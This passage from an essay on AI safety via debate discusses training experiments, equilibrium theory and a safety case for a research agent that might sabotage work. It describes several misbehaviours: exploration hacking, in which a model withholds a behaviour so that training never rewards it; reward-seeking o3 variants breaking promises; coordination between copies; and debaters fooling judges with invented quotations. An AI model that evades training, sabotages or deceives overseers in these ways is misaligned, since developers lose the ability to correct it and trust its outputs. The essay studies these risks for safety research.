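With Bob, the judge stayed close to its initial reliability for much longer, and Alice's accuracy didn't collapse. It peaked at 74.7% on new problems, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the experimenters rewarded Alice for matching the true answers. The two-point gain is small. The stability matters more because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

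Opposed rewards seem to have been important. In preliminary runs, either allowing draws or using a critic that did not train alongside Alice gave results no better than having no critic. Kovařík and Carey's warning about rewards for inconclusive debates might explain why allowing draws didn't help, though Kenton and colleagues don't test this.

### Does learning lead to an equilibrium?

Stable rewards do not prove that two debaters have reached an equilibrium, because their strategies could be cycling. Suppose Alice must hide a lie in one of two sub-claims and Bob can check only one of them. If each always responds to the other's last move, Alice moves the lie to the sub-claim Bob didn't check, Bob checks that one next, and the cycle never ends. In the only equilibrium, both choose a sub-claim at random.

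Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by matching versions of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear sign of cycling.

Even if play cycles, its average can be close to equilibrium. A debater's regret is the extra payoff per debate that the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned it. Suppose Alice and Bob debate one program many times in a zero-sum game with value *V*, and neither has a regret above *ε*. Some fixed strategy would have earned Alice an average of at least *V* against the strategies Bob played, so she earned at least *V* − *ε* on average. By the same argument applied to Bob, she earned at most *V* + *ε*. With payoffs of +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, the judge therefore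 accepts the program at a rate within *ε*/2 of the equilibrium rate.

In *AI safety by debate via regret minimization* (2023), Xinyi Chen, Angelica Chen, Foster and Hazan study when players in a debate can keep regret low with limited computation. They give conditions under which play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which players may act on shared signals. Such signals don't change the value of a zero-sum game, so if equilibrium play gives the right verdict, no further condition like Maskin's is needed. When payoffs aren't opposed, signals create more equilibria with wrong verdicts. For example, under the rule that fined them for disagreeing, Alice and Bob could use the date as a signal, calling every program correct on odd days and faulty on even ones.

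*Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics* (Cabrales and Serrano, 2011) studies what a designer can implement when players keep switching to messages that earn them more. Maskin monotonicity is replaced by a close variant, quasimonotonicity, which requires that if *a* is right in state θ but wrong in θ′, some player strictly prefers *a* to some outcome *b* in θ but not in θ′. For play to settle permanently on the right outcome, that outcome must also never be any player's worst. With two verdicts and no transfers, this second condition fails if any debater ever wants the wrong verdict. It is easy to meet if the judge can impose fines, because there is then always an outcome worse than losing the debate.

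Quasimonotonicity is harder to satisfy, because in a debate by words alone it still requires somebody's preferences to change with the truth. The players in this theory also face the same state repeatedly, while a language model in training sees a different question each time. The model learns a general way of debating, which may stop changing while the model still gets a particular kind of question wrong.

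### From training to a safety case

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. Their argument consists of four claims.

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
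3. That fraction stays small once the company deploys the agent.
4. The agent cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

For the first claim, a developer would need to prove that the debaters' equilibrium strategies don't take too much computing power. If rewards levelled off during training, that could then show that the debaters had reached a local equilibrium, where no small change of strategy helps either of them. But the equilibrium would also have to be global, meaning that no change of any size helps. Buhl and colleagues describe their evidence that training can find a global equilibrium as weak, since it consists of efficient methods for small games whose strategies can be listed in a table.

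They consider exploration hacking the main threat. A model can avoid learning a behaviour by not trying it, so that training never rewards it. Suppose Bob knows how to expose a certain kind of fault but does so only once in a million debates. In 100,000 training debates, there is a 90% chance that he never does it. His rewards level off and the training looks complete. The test Kenton and colleagues used would not reveal this, because it matches debaters only against versions from nearby stages of training, and none of those would expose the fault either.

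The safety case therefore needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters have not passed up large rewards. One proposal is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly drops, she probably wasn't holding back. Another is to take the best of many attempts by a trusted model and check that the trained debater does at least as well. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees, and they expect doing so to require new methods for looking inside models.

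The word "approximate" in the first claim also matters more than it may seem. Take the block-sensitivity protocol, in which an honest Alice always wins and Bob's random choice exposes a lie with probability at least *ρ*^−*d*. Suppose training stops when neither debater could raise its chance of winning by more than *ε*. Alice then wins at least 1 − *ε* of the time, so Bob wins at most *ε*. If she answers a fraction *γ* of questions wrongly, random choice would win him at least *γρ*^−*d*, and this can't exceed his current chance by more than *ε*. So

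*γρ*^−*d* ≤ 2*ε*, or *γ* ≤ 2*ερ*^*d*.

With *ρ* = 4, three levels and *ε* = 0.1%, Alice could be wrong on up to 12.8% of questions. The developer could run several debates per question to strengthen Bob's position, or train for much longer.

Because the guarantee covers only a fraction of cases, Buhl and colleagues restrict their argument to low-stakes settings, where a small number of errors cannot cause a disaster. The agent works in an offline data centre, for example for 12 hours at a time, then sends out something like a research paper. The developer resets the data centre after each run. A version of the model, trained to check papers, debates each paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time. Training continues throughout deployment, so the agent's incentives stay the same.

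Suppose the error rate is 1% and each run involves 1,000 actions. If errors were independent, a run would contain ten bad actions on average, and the chance of it containing the 20 needed for some plan would be about 0.3%. But an agent that could choose when to misbehave might act perfectly in 990 runs and badly throughout another ten, with the same average error rate. This is why Buhl and colleagues require that runs be unable to coordinate. They acknowledge that resets may not be enough, because copies of one system might make the same choice without communicating.

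### Two copies of one model

The debaters are often copies too. Kenton and colleagues use one set of weights for Alice and Bob, and in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 takes both sides. Sharing weights didn't stop Bob from attacking Alice in the Google DeepMind experiment, where Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later. But this is weak evidence that copies will act independently, because their rewards always added up to 1, so neither could benefit from a truce.

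A debater may sometimes malfunction. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) assumes that up to *k* players may do anything at all, and that nobody knows which ones. Each of the other players must have a strategy that is best whatever the faulty players do, and the outcome must be right despite them. Maskin monotonicity becomes *k*-monotonicity, which requires that if *a* is right in one state and wrong in another, it has fallen in the rankings of at least *k* + 1 players. One potential whistle-blower is no longer enough, since that player might be faulty. Eliaz proves that *k*-monotonicity and no veto power are sufficient if there are at least three players and *k* is less than *n*/2 − 1, where *n* is the number of players.

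Eliaz's theorem therefore doesn't cover an ordinary debate with two debaters, since it needs five to tolerate one fault. If at least four of the five are truth-leaning, at least four want a correct program accepted and at least four want a faulty one rejected. At least three debaters are then in both groups and change their preference with the truth, and *k*-monotonicity requires only two. If only three are truth-leaning, as few as one may change preference, and the condition then fails.

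Five copies of one model would not give a designer much protection, however. If a misleading phrase in a program's documentation makes one copy malfunction, it will probably affect all five. The bound *k* is meaningful only if faults are at least partly independent, so a designer would want debaters with different training.

### What trained debaters try to achieve

In the last section, rewards could deter Alice from lying only if she valued them. Højmark and colleagues tested a similar idea by changing what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy learned from invented documents that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

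| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

A debater like the later version would respond strongly to rewards, as implementation theory requires. It would be honest if it thought the judge rewarded honesty, so its honesty would be only as reliable as the judge. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model has nothing to keep it behaving as intended when no grader is present. If it seeks reward only to protect some other goal, it has no reason to go on pleasing graders who can no longer affect that goal.

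*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

The kind of model that results may depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose 1,000 successful attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit useful for only one kind could be reinforced in about ten attempts, while reasoning about what the grader rewards could be reinforced in all 1,000. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments of this kind.

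Training can also spread traits that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. If *T* is the average level of a trait, *s* is its level in a particular answer, and *ω* is the factor by which an update changes the probability of that answer, then

change in *T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*).

Suppose half of Alice's arguments are strong, and 60% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones promote a certain software library. The judge ignores the library and rewards strength, so an update makes strong arguments 1.2 times as likely and weak ones 0.8 times as likely. The share of arguments that promote the library rises from 40% to 44%. If Alice never promoted the library, *s* would always be 0, the covariance would be 0 and training would leave the share at 0. Exploration hacking works for the same reason, because training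 cannot reinforce an argument that Bob never uses.

Kenton and colleagues tried to give their debaters bad motives by instructing Alice to give wrong answers and, in some runs with a weakened judge, telling Bob to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. At first Alice made inexplicable leaps and occasionally gave herself away, and Bob overlooked her blatant errors. As training went on, Alice began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. With the weakened judge, Bob kept inventing errors, and training did not correct this.

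This is encouraging because it shows rewards can overcome an instruction to lie. But an instruction is a mild form of misalignment, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that solving the problem correctly was just the easier way for Alice to win. A model with a lasting goal of deceiving might resist training in ways that a model following a prompt would not.

A trained language model may also have no consistent preferences. De Clippel's *Behavioral Implementation* (2014) drops the assumption that players rank the outcomes, and uses only what they would choose from each menu of outcomes. Suppose *a* is the right outcome in state θ. The designer needs a menu *X*_i for each player *i* from which that player chooses *a* in θ. In any state θ′ where *a* is wrong, at least one player must choose something else from their menu. If choices do follow a ranking, this condition reduces to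 Maskin monotonicity.

Suppose the judge can accept, repair or scrap Alice's program, and should repair it if it is faulty. If the judge offers all three options, Alice always picks "repair" because it is the middle one. If the judge offers only "accept" and "repair", she picks "accept" when the program is correct and "repair" when it is faulty. No single ranking explains her choices about a correct program, but they are still useful to a judge who doesn't offer "scrap".

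A debate could meet this condition if the designer knew how the debaters choose from every menu the rules give them. But a language model may choose differently when the same options are reordered or described differently, and de Clippel's theory doesn't cover such a debater. Training may reduce this problem for prompts that the debaters see often. Kenton and colleagues told Bob to confirm correct solutions in some runs and to make the strongest case against Alice in others, and Bob learned the same adversarial behaviour either way.

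### Judges that can be fooled

Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge by default, unless the rules restrict them. They describe similar behaviour in a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, where Alice's accuracy rose but Bob learned to win with spurious objections.

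With a weaker judge, which could not reason at length before answering, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and restored her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge. The extra round improved the arguments less than the verdicts, because Alice also began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

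*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning easily exploits models that judge school mathematics answers without special preparation. The answers that fooled these judges were ordinary wrong solutions.

These failures undermine the theorems about evidence, which assume that a debater cannot demonstrate something false. Testing a judge on typical claims can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose each invented fault has an independent 5% chance of convincing the judge, and Bob can think of 50 of them. There is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed, and training rewards him for finding it. A judge that was 95% reliable against randomly chosen invented faults would then reject most correct programs.

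An honest Bob has the opposite difficulty, because he can know the state and still have nothing that this particular judge will accept as evidence. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the true answers. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he made slow progress when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth.

People seem to make better judges in some respects. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* asked participants to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after reading a debate. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser who argued for one side made no significant difference. Model judges started out much more accurate, and debate had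 mixed effects on them. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that was not statistically significant.

Even after a debate, the human judges were wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining their votes in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No voting or discussion scheme significantly improved the accuracy of groups of model judges. When the judges in a group were alike, minorities with the right background belief gave up their answer more often than minorities with the wrong belief switched to the correct answer. In groups of different models, the pattern reversed.
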